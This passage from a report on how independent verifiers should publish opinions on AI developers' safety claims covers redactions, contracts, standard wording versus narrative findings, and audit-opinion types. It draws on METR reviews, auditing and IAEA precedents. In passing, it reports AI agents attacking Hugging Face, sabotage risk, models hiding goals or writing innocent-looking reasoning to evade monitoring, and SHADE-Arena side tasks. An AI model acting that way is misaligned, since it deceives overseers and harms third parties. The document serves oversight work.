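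Verifiers have their own interest in publishing as much evidence as they can. Cotra argues that when they explain their evidence and methods, outsiders can tell which of them are competent, and companies find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. But verifiers also withhold material. Cotra notes that METR published a description of its methods in the Hugging Face investigation but not its prompts or code.

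### Deadlines and departures

A developer with unlimited time to review a draft can in practice block its publication. METR's November review assessed models as they stood on 15 July, almost four months earlier. Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least quarterly. If the developer could spend three months reviewing each draft, every report would come out when the next was due.

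The contract can allow the verifier to publish after a set period, such as three weeks. If the two sides still disagree about a passage by then, the verifier can leave it out for now and tell readers that it did. The passage stays confidential while the dispute continues, and readers get the rest on time.

The developer should also have a chance to correct mistakes. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes to wording and method after feedback from Anthropic, and disclosed this. The contract should make such comments advisory, or the two sides may end up negotiating the wording of the conclusion.

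Either side may want to end the work early. The developer can reasonably expect the verifier to return the developer's files and keep its secrets. The verifier needs permission to state publicly that the work ended, at what stage and at whose request. It should also remain free to take a serious concern to the developer's board or to another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Charnock and colleagues recommend this for serious or unresolved concerns whether or not the work ends early.

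### Keeping the developer's secrets

Developers have good reason to refuse access to a verifier that cannot keep information confidential, and many leaks start with ordinary office habits. METR warns its staff against putting sensitive information in calendar entries, which appear on the screens used for booking rooms. It also warns them about rooms with poor soundproofing and about forecasting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge. Staff use codenames for unreleased models even when everyone in the conversation knows which model is meant.

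Only the researchers working on an evaluation can generate or see the model's responses, and they use a private copy of METR's code that other colleagues can't open. METR logs slips and near misses and reviews each one. It also recognises people who handle confidential material carefully, which should make them more willing to admit mistakes. METR allows only approved software on its computers, and an automated system escalates any security alert that stays unresolved for 12 hours. METR increased its security spending after this year's two attacks.

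METR also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside accountant examines whether its security controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type II report would also cover whether the controls worked over a period of months. Organisations normally share the full SOC 2 report only in confidence. So a developer may be able to read the evidence for METR's security, but the public has to trust another opinion based on evidence it can't see.

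Tight secrecy inside the verifier can make its opinion worse. If only three people can see the transcripts, their colleagues can't catch any misreadings. The contract should let the verifier bring in at least one reviewer from outside the project, under the same restrictions, before it publishes.

### When to decline the work

A verifier can do private research for a developer on almost any terms, as long as nobody presents the result as public assurance. If it means to publish an opinion, it should be much stricter. A strict rule would have ruled out METR's October review, which was of some use to readers, but a verifier that accepts a veto once will find the next one harder to refuse. It should decline if the developer insists on any of these terms:

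- a veto over publication, or a right to redact the verifier's conclusions;
- a ban on disclosing that it redacted something, or whether the missing material mattered;
- sole control over what evidence the verifier sees, with no right to report refusals;
- freedom to change the claim and keep using the old opinion;
- an unlimited period for reviewing the draft;
- payment or future access that depends on a favourable result;
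- a ban on telling anyone that the verifier has left.

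## Writing the statement and saying what was left out

The verifier has to explain its conclusion to people who will never read the full report. Its public statement needs eleven parts: an addressee, the claim and its version, the model and dates covered, the criteria, the work done, the access the verifier had, the level of assurance, the conclusion, a redaction statement, any conflicts of interest, and the events that would make the opinion lapse. Most of these take only a sentence or two.

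Where these disclosures appear also matters. In March 2026, METR disclosed in an appendix that Anthropic could veto its review. By November, METR was putting a summary of redactions at the top, where even someone who reads only the first paragraph will see it.

### An invented specimen

In this fictional example, a company called Dunmore AI tests whether its model can break into computer networks. The test has four families of tasks, with 50 runs in each, and the model succeeds in 8 of the 200 runs. Dunmore AI claims that the model succeeds in under 10% of runs, overall and in each family. A verifier called the Pell Institute checks the claim and publishes the statement below.

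> *Invented specimen*
>
> 1. **Addressee.** This opinion is for anyone deciding whether to use, insure or regulate Dunmore 4.
> 2. **Claim.** "In our network-intrusion test, Dunmore 4 succeeded in under 10% of runs, overall and in each of four task families." (Dunmore AI, Safety Summary, version 2.1, page 6.)
> 3. **Model and dates.** Dunmore AI ran the test from 9 to 13 February on the version of Dunmore 4 that it released on 2 March. We finished our work on 20 March.
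> 4. **Criteria.** A run is a success if the model copies the target file within two hours without human help. The percentages describe only the 200 runs in this test and do not predict how often the model would succeed in other runs.
> 5. **Work.** We rescored all 200 runs from the transcripts, searched the logs for runs that Dunmore AI had not counted, and repeated 40 runs ourselves, with similar results. We did not design tests of our own.
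> 6. **Access.** We saw the transcripts, the scoring code and the logs. Dunmore AI refused our request to interview the staff who chose the tasks, the only request it refused. This does not affect our opinion, which concerns only the results.
> 7. **Assurance.** We give reasonable assurance.
> 8. **Conclusion.** In our opinion, the evidence supports the claim in all material respects.
> 9. **Redactions.** At Dunmore AI's request, we left out the names of the task families and the number of successes in each, because they would show an attacker where the model is strongest. We saw this information, and only our conclusion about the separate families depends on it. We agree with the redactions.
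> 10. **Interests.** Dunmore AI paid us a fixed fee before we began and gave us free use of the model. Nobody on our team has a financial interest in Dunmore AI or is seeking work there.
> 11. **Lapse.** This opinion lapses if Dunmore AI retrains the model, gives it new tools or rewords the claim, and after 20 September in any case. If we learn of runs that Dunmore AI did not count, we will withdraw the opinion on our website.

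Readers can check this conclusion's claim about the overall rate, but not its claim about the families. Eight successes in 200 runs is 4%, well under 10%. For a family's rate to be under 10%, it can have at most four successes in its 50 runs. An even spread would give each family two, but if all eight fell in one family, its rate would be 16% and the claim would be false. Only someone who has seen the four counts can tell, so readers have to take the Pell Institute's word about the families, as item 9 makes clear.

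Dunmore AI first wrote "succeeds", but the Pell Institute insisted on "succeeded" because the present tense would have turned a report of 200 runs into a claim about the model's underlying success rate. If the runs are independent, 8 successes in 200 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 8% for that rate, so it would probably still be correct to say that the overall rate is below 10%. But even if the successes were spread evenly, with 2 in 50 for each family, the interval for each family would reach about 14%. The test is therefore too small to show that the underlying rate is below 10% in every family.

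Items 6 and 9 cover different gaps. The Pell Institute never interviewed the staff who chose the tasks, so neither it nor its readers know how fairly those tasks represent real attacks. The Institute did see the four counts, but its readers did not. If it had written only that "some information was unavailable", readers could not have told whether the Institute had seen that information.

### Versions, wording and expiry in real reviews

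The version number matters because revisions can change what a verifier concludes. METR (2026) reviewed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. It published both reviews but directed readers to the earlier one because Anthropic had not yet updated the public report.

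The conclusion should repeat the exact words of the claim. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by that summer's models was "very low, but not completely negligible". In its October 2025 review, METR agreed in the summary that the risk was "low", and later in the text agreed with "very low" for Anthropic's internal use of Claude Opus 4. Someone who read only the summary could not have known whether METR had dropped "very" on purpose.

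A broad claim also needs a conclusion for each of its main parts. In March, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about Opus 4.6 but recorded "Uncertain" for one supporting claim, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. A reader who cares mainly about deception would want to know about that uncertainty.

A verifier that takes no fee may still receive other benefits that it needs to disclose. METR discloses on its website that developers give it free model access, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A rough estimate of what that access is worth would help readers.

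A verifier can decide what would make its opinion lapse by listing the assumptions behind it and asking which could stop being true. METR wrote that its confidence about Opus 4.6 came partly from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. A major incident would therefore be a reason to reopen the review. METR also asked Anthropic to add to its own list the assumption that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale. Another developer might have weaker safeguards, which would give the model more opportunities for sabotage.

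### METR's four criteria for judging redactions

The Pell Institute agreed with Dunmore AI's redactions but did not explain what standard it used. METR has published one. In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the planned redactions to Anthropic's pilot report. METR judged them on four criteria, which it used again in March 2026.

| Criterion | What METR considers | October 2025 | March 2026 |
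|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of material the developer removed, and how much | Fairly small technical passages about training, data filtering, differences between models and internal research | Five passages |
| Justification | Whether it agrees with the developer's public reasons | It agreed | It agreed, but suggested a fuller label for one passage |
| Balance of interests | Whether the redactions fairly balance the developer's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency | They did | They did, but Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
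| Materiality | Whether the missing content matters to METR's assessment | Some of it did | It had no large influence |

In both reports, Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred. In October, METR confirmed that the marks were complete. That assurance lets readers see which arguments have gaps, without having to wonder whether unmarked paragraphs were also cut.

The October review shows that a redaction can be justified and still remove important evidence. Anthropic had removed its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and that Opus 4.1 was not dramatically different from Opus 4. The evidence included estimates of effective compute, which is how much computing power a model's performance would have required if algorithms had stayed the same. METR accepted the redaction because it thought the estimates would plausibly help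 competitors, but it had relied on the removed evidence to judge what Opus 4 could do and to agree that the report's conclusion also applied to Opus 4.1. It recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed. Anthropic then told readers that it had shared an estimate with METR and added some details about how Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 differed.

METR also disclosed that it could not directly verify the estimates. For these, readers were relying on METR, which was relying on Anthropic. A redaction statement that left out METR's reliance on Anthropic would have made the evidence sound stronger than it was.

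In March, Anthropic gave "intellectual property protection" as its reason for four of the five redactions. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. The distinction matters because commercial sensitivity is a broader reason, which could cover almost any number a company finds awkward. Anthropic attributed the fifth redaction to "public safety reasons". METR would have added operational security, which would help readers judge how long the information needs to stay secret.

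As worded, METR's fourth criterion covers only redactions that are material to METR's *disagreements* with the developer. This is too narrow, because readers most need a warning when a favourable conclusion depends on something they can't see. In both reviews, METR went further than the criterion requires and reported how much the missing material had influenced its conclusions in general.

A bigger weakness is that METR applies the criteria only to text that the developer wrote and then removed. In March, METR also relied on private correspondence that had never been in Anthropic's report, and did not review whether Anthropic should have included it. In its May review of another Anthropic report, METR had no marked redactions to judge, even though the report relied substantially on non-public evidence such as internal tests. A developer could satisfy all four criteria by keeping sensitive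 evidence out of its first draft. Verifiers should apply the criteria to everything important that they relied on, wherever they found it.

### Saying more without giving away the secret

Cotra offers a useful standard for how much to publish. Outsiders generally have to trust that a verifier isn't lying, but as far as possible they shouldn't have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions. If the Pell Institute writes that no family had more than four successes, readers only have to trust that it counted honestly, whereas if it writes that the results were reassuring, they also have to trust its judgment of what is reassuring. So when a verifier must remove details, it should try to replace them with a fact.

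An evaluator can name the types of evidence it left out. Sato, who works at METR, did this in an online comment about METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. Sato wrote that METR had removed details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report to OpenAI, and that none of this had affected METR's conclusions or tone. The list reveals nothing confidential, and it would be more useful in the report itself than in a comment thread.

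A verifier can also publish its questions when it can't publish the answers. For the October review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that it had not trained the model in a way that would silently weaken a dangerous capability. METR published the whole checklist but not Anthropic's replies, so rival experts can at least look for questions METR failed to ask.

METR described one of the replies in general terms. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Such pressure can teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning, which makes the model harder to monitor. The exchange gives readers some idea of how much to trust the other replies.

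Paraphrase worked well in the March review. Anthropic had reported Opus 4.6's score on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. METR published this without describing the problems. It also said that it was now slightly less worried about the score but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

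A range can replace an exact figure as long as it lies entirely on one side of the threshold readers care about. "Between 5% and 15%" is useless for judging a claim of under 10%. The Pell Institute's readers can already infer from the claim that every family had from zero to four successes. If Dunmore AI let the institute write "from one to three", readers would learn that no family was above 6%, and attackers still wouldn't know which family was the worst.

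Finally, the verifier can mark each conclusion that depends on hidden evidence. METR labelled some of its objections as resolved by private correspondence. For example, it had wanted more analysis of why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic explained the cause privately, and METR dropped the objection. Readers never learned the explanation, but they know what the objection was and that METR accepted a hidden answer. The label may also encourage a developer to publish more. After METR had marked another objection as privately resolved, Anthropic added information to its revised report, and METR could remove the entry.

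### When the wording gives the secret away

Even a careful statement can reveal what the verifier agreed to hide, sometimes through simple arithmetic. If the Pell Institute published the total of eight and the counts for three families, say two, one and one, anyone could work out that the fourth had four.

Naming the developer or the model can also be revealing. When METR works on an unreleased model, it treats the developer's identity and the timetable as some of its most restricted information. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic referred to one model only as "Model 2", a label that let readers see which findings applied to it. Even so, Mowshowitz speculated in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that the model might be specialised for internal tasks or too dangerous to release.

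METR had to reword one of its minor objections in March because the original revealed too much about how Anthropic had changed the scale and training of its models between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In the published version, METR still explains that the changes were plausibly large enough that Opus 4.5's good behaviour would not be strong evidence about Opus 4.6. Readers can therefore understand METR's doubt without seeing the details. METR found that this wasn't possible with some of the November redactions.

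Reservations are hardest to write when they name a danger. Suppose one of Dunmore AI's families consisted of attacks on water-treatment plants, and the Pell Institute counted five successes in 50, or 10%, which makes that part of the claim false. If the Pell Institute wrote that the evidence supports the claim "except for attacks on water-treatment plants", it would warn the plants but also tip off attackers.

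Leaving out the family's name helps only a little, because an attacker who can use the model can try all four families. Before it sees the results, the Pell Institute should decide whether to name families. If it named them only when the results were good, readers could infer from a missing name that the results were bad.

Delay makes more sense if Dunmore AI can fix the problem, for instance by blocking such requests. The Pell Institute could hold back the details for a fixed period, provided Dunmore AI stopped making the claim in the meantime. Otherwise a water company might rely on the claim. Delay is much less useful when no fix is likely, since the reason for waiting would never go away.

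Vaguer wording is acceptable if it leaves readers less informed without misleading them. The Pell Institute could write that the evidence does not support the claim for every family. It should not write only that the model succeeded in 4% of runs, which would be true but would hide the failure. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" had a similar fault. The vaguer "roughly two", which METR preferred according to Brinsa, would have misled fewer readers.

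The verifier may find no wording that protects the secret without misleading people. It should then refuse to publish a favourable opinion, even though attackers may guess the reason. Attackers might have found the weakness anyway, but a favourable opinion would lead the water company to trust a claim that the verifier knew to be false.

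## Choosing between standard wording and narrative findings

The Pell Institute ended its invented statement with a stock sentence saying that the evidence supports the claim "in all material respects". METR writes its conclusions from scratch each time and includes pages of reasoning. A verifier can report on confidential evidence in either form or combine the two.

### What each form gives the reader

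With standard wording, a standard-setter writes the possible conclusions in advance and the verifier picks one. The main benefit is that opinions are easier to compare. An insurer covering six developers could put six opinions side by side and see at once which one differed. Readers who know the usual wording will also notice when a report adds a qualification such as "except for".

Narrative findings have no such baseline. With a fixed scale, METR would have had to choose between "low" and "very low" in its October 2025 review.

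Fixed wording also leaves less to negotiate. A developer commenting on a narrative draft can ask for "some" in place of "substantial", and each such request may look reasonable on its own. If there are only four possible conclusions, the developer has to ask for a different one, which is much harder to present as a change of tone. Some of the bargaining will probably move to the wording of the claim, which is another reason to settle the claim early.

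Standard wording loses detail. A verifier who is nearly certain and one who is barely convinced sign the same sentence, so the evidence looks firmer and more uniform than it is. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's pace, which had a wide range, would have lost most of its content if METR had reported it only as "supported" or "not supported". People also sign stock sentences without much thought, and readers skip them.

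In a narrative, a verifier can convey degrees of doubt, explain an unfamiliar method and report something that nobody thought to ask about. But narratives are long and hard to compare, and a timid verifier can hide its worst finding deep in the text. When the evidence is confidential, every extra sentence is also something the developer may want to redact or an attacker may learn from, whereas standard wording reveals very little.

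### How auditors came to use both

Britain's Companies Act of 1900 required an annual audit of every registered company. In 1934 the New York Stock Exchange began to require an annual audit report from its listed companies, with standard paragraphs on what the auditor had examined and concluded. In the American form, the auditor stated that the accounts "fairly present" the company's position under "accepted principles of accounting". Standard-setters revised the text several times over the following decades, but clean reports on different companies remained nearly identical apart from the names and dates.

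Investors complained that the standard audit opinion was only a pass or fail mark. An auditor could spend thousands of hours inside a bank, learn which loan estimates were least reliable, and then publish the same few paragraphs as the auditor of a much simpler business. These complaints grew after the 2008 financial crisis, when banks collapsed soon after receiving clean opinions.

Britain was first, requiring auditors of large listed companies from 2013 to describe the main risks of material misstatement and explain how they had applied materiality. The international standard ISA 701 followed at the end of 2016 with "key audit matters", those the auditor judged most important in that year's audit. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors in the United States, adopted its own version, AS 3101, in 2017. It defines a "critical audit matter" as one that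 the auditor told the company's audit committee about, or should have, that relates to material accounts or disclosures, and that required especially challenging, subjective or complex judgment. The auditor must explain why the matter was critical and how the audit addressed it.

Both standards kept the pass-or-fail sentence and added the narrative to it. ISA 701 also lets the auditor leave out a key audit matter in extremely rare cases, if the harm from disclosing it would outweigh the benefit to the public. A verifier of biological evaluations would need that exception far more often than a financial auditor does.

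### Whether the narrative told investors anything new

Researchers have tested the British reform by watching share prices and trading volumes, which should move when a report containing news comes out. Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom*, studied four years around the change. They compared companies that had to switch with companies that did not, because trading might have changed across the whole market for unrelated reasons. They found no sign that investors learned more from the expanded reports in the days around publication.

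Later research on the same British reports tested three explanations for why investors had not reacted to the new material. The findings supported the explanation that investors had learned about the risks from other sources before auditors began to describe them. There was no delayed reaction over a longer window, which counted against the explanation that investors needed more time to digest the material. The risks also bore on how the market valued companies, so the auditors had not been describing irrelevant ones.

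*Consequences of the expanded audit report for small and high-risk companies* found that trading volume around annual reports rose only marginally on London's Alternative Investment Market, and even that result was fragile. One would expect a larger effect there, because the paper describes the information available to investors as relatively poor. In Hong Kong, Liao, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2022), in *Consequences of the Adoption of the Expanded Auditor's Report*, found evidence that the new paragraphs contained little that was specific to the company or relevant to its value, a sign that narratives can also become boilerplate.

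American results look similar. In 2020, PCAOB staff studied the first critical audit matters and found no systematic evidence that investors responded to their content.

In an experiment by Christensen, Glover and Wolfe (2014), however, business school graduates read material about a company and decided whether they would invest. Those who read a critical audit matter paragraph were more likely to change their decision than those who saw only the standard report. They were also more likely to change it than those who read the same information in the company's own footnotes, so part of the effect came from hearing it from the auditor. Adding a paragraph that explained how the auditor had resolved the matter weakened the effect.

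The two kinds of evidence are fairly consistent, because the graduates knew only what the researchers told them about the company, while professional investors have analysts, earnings calls and the footnotes. Auditors also write mostly about matters the company has already disclosed, since AS 3101 does not expect them to reveal new information about a company unless they need it to explain why a matter was critical.

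People who read opinions on AI evaluations are more like the graduates, since they often have no other source for facts such as the scores of unreleased models. The disappointing market studies are therefore weak evidence against using narrative in AI, though the Hong Kong result is a fair warning about what happens when every report must include it. The experiment also suggests that a verifier that raises a problem should say whether it resolved the problem, because readers may otherwise take an ordinary difficulty as a sign of serious trouble.

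A narrative may also improve the work it describes. Other research on the British reform found that financial reporting improved afterwards. Companies' earnings showed fewer signs of manipulation, and fewer companies narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. Audit fees and delays did not change significantly. Britain changed its rules for audit committees' reports at the same time, so the auditors' paragraphs may not explain all of the improvement. But it makes sense that managers take more care over an estimate when they know the auditor will discuss it in public.

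### One form of words for 190 countries

For decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used standard wording to report conclusions drawn from confidential evidence. Its inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and each year it publishes a short statement of its conclusions. The full report goes to its Board of Governors, while the public gets only the statement and some background, once the board releases them. In *Agenda item 5(c)*, the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna (2026) asked the board in June to release both for 2025.

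The wording depends on what a country has agreed to. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a country accepts checks on all its nuclear material. An additional protocol lets inspectors see more information and visit more places. IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* sets out the sentence for each case, and the IAEA has given the number of countries in each group for 2024:

| What the country has agreed to | What the IAEA concluded | Countries in 2024 |
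|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, all evaluations finished | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
| The same, with evaluations still going on | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 61 |
| Comprehensive agreement only | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 31 |
| Agreement covering particular items (India, Israel and Pakistan) | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities | 3 |
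| Voluntary agreement with a nuclear-weapon state | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreement allows | 5 |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated protocol for small quantities | No conclusion | 15 |

The IAEA uses "all" for the first group because it looked for secret material and activities there and found no sign of them. It uses "declared" for the second and third groups, for which it gives no such assurance. An AI verifier could make the same distinction in its standard wording, with one sentence for when it has searched the developer's systems for unreported tests and another for when it has checked only the tests the developer handed over.

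Standard wording changes so little that readers can follow it over time. *The IAEAs Safeguards Statement for 2000*, an extract published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), lists seven countries for which the International Atomic Energy Agency drew a separate, broader conclusion. By 2024, 75 countries had that conclusion, and readers could see that Morocco had just joined them.

The same standard sentence can cover very different situations, though. IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) applied the "declared" conclusion to all 45 countries with a comprehensive agreement and no additional protocol, including Iran and Syria. In the background section, the agency wrote that Iran had barred several experienced inspectors, which "directly and seriously affected" its work there, and that a building destroyed in Syria in 2007 was very likely an undeclared reactor. These findings don't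 contradict the standard sentence, which concerns only declared material. But someone who read only that sentence would have put Iran in the same class as a country with almost no uranium.

The EU (2026) told the board that the agency had again been unable to draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine, because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from some of its material. The standard wording groups Ukraine with countries whose evaluations are merely unfinished.

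Governments also quote the parts of a report that suit them. In Tasnim's *IAEA Report Affirms No Diversion of Nuclear Material in Iran* (2015), Iran's ambassador to the IAEA called the absence of any sign of diversion the most important point in a special report on the country. The IAEA had also concluded in that report that Iran carried out coordinated work relevant to a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003. Adding a narrative does not stop people from quoting only the standard sentence, so a verifier has to write a conclusion that will not mislead when quoted alone.

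Leaving a country out is even harder to interpret. For 2023 the IAEA drew a conclusion about all 189 countries where it applied safeguards, but for 2024 it did so for only 175 of 190. The other 15 had kept an old protocol, meant for countries with little or no nuclear material, that suspends the agency's right to inspect. They had done nothing new, but the IAEA had stopped drawing conclusions about countries under that protocol. It had announced the change in a footnote the year before. A reader who only counted conclusions might have thought the world had become more dangerous.

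For 2025 the agency drew no conclusion about previously known material at several Iranian facilities, for a much more worrying reason. According to IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, not far below weapons grade, when Israel began attacking its nuclear sites in June 2025. The agency has had no access to the enrichment plants since then and cannot say how much material is left or where it is. It had warned Iran in January that it could not rule out diversion without reports and access.

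A missing conclusion can mean an outdated form or a lost stockpile of near-weapons-grade uranium, and readers can only learn which from the narrative. An AI verifier that publishes a regular table of opinions should explain every blank.

### Cotra's case for publishing evidence first

Cotra would object to borrowing either the auditors' formula or the inspectors'. Cotra's argument, published in September 2026, starts from the need for shared technical standards on loss of control, where people can no longer control an AI system. Companies can manage the risk separately for a while, but a lasting reduction will probably require industry-wide, international standards. Nobody can write those without knowing how large the risk is now, what each company does about it, and how well those measures work. No company's public claims cover all the important questions.

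Cotra concludes that outside investigators should prioritize producing evidence over verification. They should form hypotheses about the risk, find many ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as they can, because verdicts alone would not give anyone the material to write standards.

Other developers would be among the main readers. Cotra observes that competitors find it legally and socially hard to share details privately, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from published papers and reports, which are seldom detailed enough for them to copy the work. Publication also involves scientists outside AI companies. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less than company staff from moving fast, so they would probably weigh safety against speed differently.

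The first of these benefits conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's November assessment, that rivals could use the details to go faster. A rival would learn much less about building stronger models from a description of how a company monitors its AI agents than from a description of its training methods. Separating the two is harder when the same experiment bears on both, and Cotra accepts that in those cases redactions will keep transparency incomplete.

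The strongest argument for fixed wording now is that some readers must make decisions before the science matures. An insurer has to set this year's premium, and a legislator has to vote on a current bill. They need to know whether a developer ran the test it described and got the score it reported, and a verifier can already tell them in a standard sentence.

The history of auditing gives this argument some support. When American auditors began certifying that accounts followed "accepted principles of accounting", the profession had written down very few of those principles, and it didn't begin its first series of bulletins on them until 1939. Having to sign that statement gave accountants a reason to work out what it meant. But they could also read the published accounts of one another's clients and argue about the treatment of real cases. AI verifiers mostly can't see the evidence behind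 one another's opinions, as Cotra points out.

A standard opinion on a narrow claim does not harm Cotra's programme as long as the verifier also publishes what it learned. Standard wording is risky for a broader claim, such as "the risk of losing control of this model is low", because two verifiers could sign it after measuring different things. Their identical wording would then wrongly suggest that they agree.

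### What METR's August narrative disclosed

Cotra helped write the report that comes closest to this ideal. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators described what they had learned about how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They answered seven questions without giving an overall verdict, and devoted much of the report to their access and its limits.

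OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, and it agreed on the questions with METR, including one that OpenAI had asked for. METR listed what the investigation left out: whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. Some readers used this list to argue that OpenAI had drawn the scope far too narrowly, which they could not have done if METR had not disclosed the limits.

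The account of the data is even more useful, because it
gives details that would have been lost in a line reading "access: adequate". OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out in a draft that the set was incomplete. Because the complaint was specific, OpenAI could fix the problem, and it invited the team back and provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search that METR described in the published report. The investigators then took 100 random messages from the board where the agents had communicated and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on that board.

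METR was just as specific about redactions. Its private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets, so readers can tell which words came from a model. It used angle brackets where it was unsure what the original meant. OpenAI also removed some figures about the length of the transcripts, and METR marked where they had been.

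The report is detailed, but it opens with a sentence close to standard wording, which states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. METR gave much the same assurance in its Frontier Risk Report that spring. If METR keeps the sentence the same from one report to the next, readers will notice when it changes.

The August report also shows how pressure can affect a narrative. OpenAI's comments went beyond factual errors and secrets, and METR changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR also said it was aware that a report could discourage developers from inviting investigators in after future incidents, and that this affected its judgment while drafting and editing. It stood by its substantive conclusions. The admission is unusually frank, but readers cannot tell which passages would have been more critical without this concern.

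A conclusion in standard wording would have protected METR from some of this pressure, but no sensible one was available. One of the seven questions was how the agents' reasoning had changed during the attack, which no list of approved answers could have covered.

### Which form to use

Standard wording fits when the claim is definite, the criteria are public and several competent verifiers would check it in roughly the same way. Dunmore AI's claim about its network-intrusion test meets these conditions, as would a claim that a developer ran a published set of tests before releasing a model. Standard wording becomes more valuable as the number of opinions grows, because readers can compare them. European law goes further and prescribes fixed grades for audits of large online platforms.

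Narrative findings are appropriate when the question is open, the method is new, or the verifier's access was so unusual that readers need a detailed account of it. Incident investigations nearly always fall into this category, and for now most judgments about loss of control do too. A verifier should not invent a grade for them just because readers would like one.

Many reviews have some parts that suit standard wording and others that need a narrative. For these, the auditors' hybrid of a fixed conclusion followed by the reasons for it works best. METR's November review of Anthropic's Risk Report could have taken this form. METR could have stated its agreement about the level of risk in a standard sentence, which would have been easy to compare with its other reviews, and discussed the warning threshold in the narrative.

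Confidentiality limits how much narrative the verifier can attach, but it should not change which conclusion the verifier picks. If the reasons are too hazardous to publish, the verifier can give the standard conclusion with a short redaction statement, provided the claim is narrow enough for the conclusion to stand on its own. If the claim is broad and readers can see none of the reasoning, the standard conclusion will look much more authoritative than is justified, so the verifier should narrow the claim or withhold the conclusion.

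The attached reasons must not undermine the conclusion. ISA 701 forbids auditors to describe a problem as a key audit matter when it calls for a modified opinion. Suppose Dunmore AI had refused to show the Pell Institute the transcripts for one family of attacks. The institute would have to change its usual favourable sentence rather than mention the missing transcripts three paragraphs later, since many readers would never get that far.

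## Deciding between a clean, qualified or adverse opinion and a disclaimer

If Dunmore AI had refused to show those transcripts, the Pell Institute would have had to decide how far to change its favourable sentence. Accountants decide such cases by asking two questions. Has the auditor found an error, or could the auditor not get the evidence that would show whether there is one? And does the problem affect only part of the accounts, or the accounts as a whole? The international standard on the subject, *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, or ISA 705, combines the answers in a grid:

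| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has found an error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A clean opinion means that the auditor found no material error in the accounts and no material gap in the evidence. In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts except in a stated respect. An adverse opinion means that the accounts as a whole are wrong, and a disclaimer means that the auditor could not reach a conclusion. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), which the Irish regulator revised in May, keeps these categories and the criteria for choosing between them unchanged.

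A problem is "pervasive" if it spreads beyond particular items in the accounts, or if those items make up a substantial proportion of the whole. A gap in the notes is pervasive if the missing information is fundamental to understanding the accounts. In the standard's sample reports, a company that values its stock by the wrong method gets a qualified opinion, because the auditor can say which figures are wrong and by how much. A company that leaves a subsidiary out of its group accounts gets an adverse opinion, because the omission distorts many of the figures.

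Qualified opinions appear in both rows of the grid, so readers have to tell the two kinds apart by their wording. The auditor writes "except for the effects of" the matter when there is a known error, and "except for the possible effects of" it when evidence is missing. ISA 705 rules out phrases such as "subject to" because they are not clear or forceful enough.

An auditor can also draw attention to a fact without modifying the opinion. In an "emphasis of matter" paragraph, the auditor highlights something the company has properly disclosed, such as a large lawsuit, because readers need it to understand the accounts. Suppose Dunmore AI correctly states on page 9 of its summary that each run lasted only two hours. The Pell Institute could emphasise this, since a real attacker would have longer, and still give a clean opinion. Auditors use a separate "other matter" paragraph for facts that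 are not in the accounts but help readers understand the audit, and a redaction statement would fit there. Neither paragraph can replace a modified opinion when a problem calls for one.

### Grading the 200-run test

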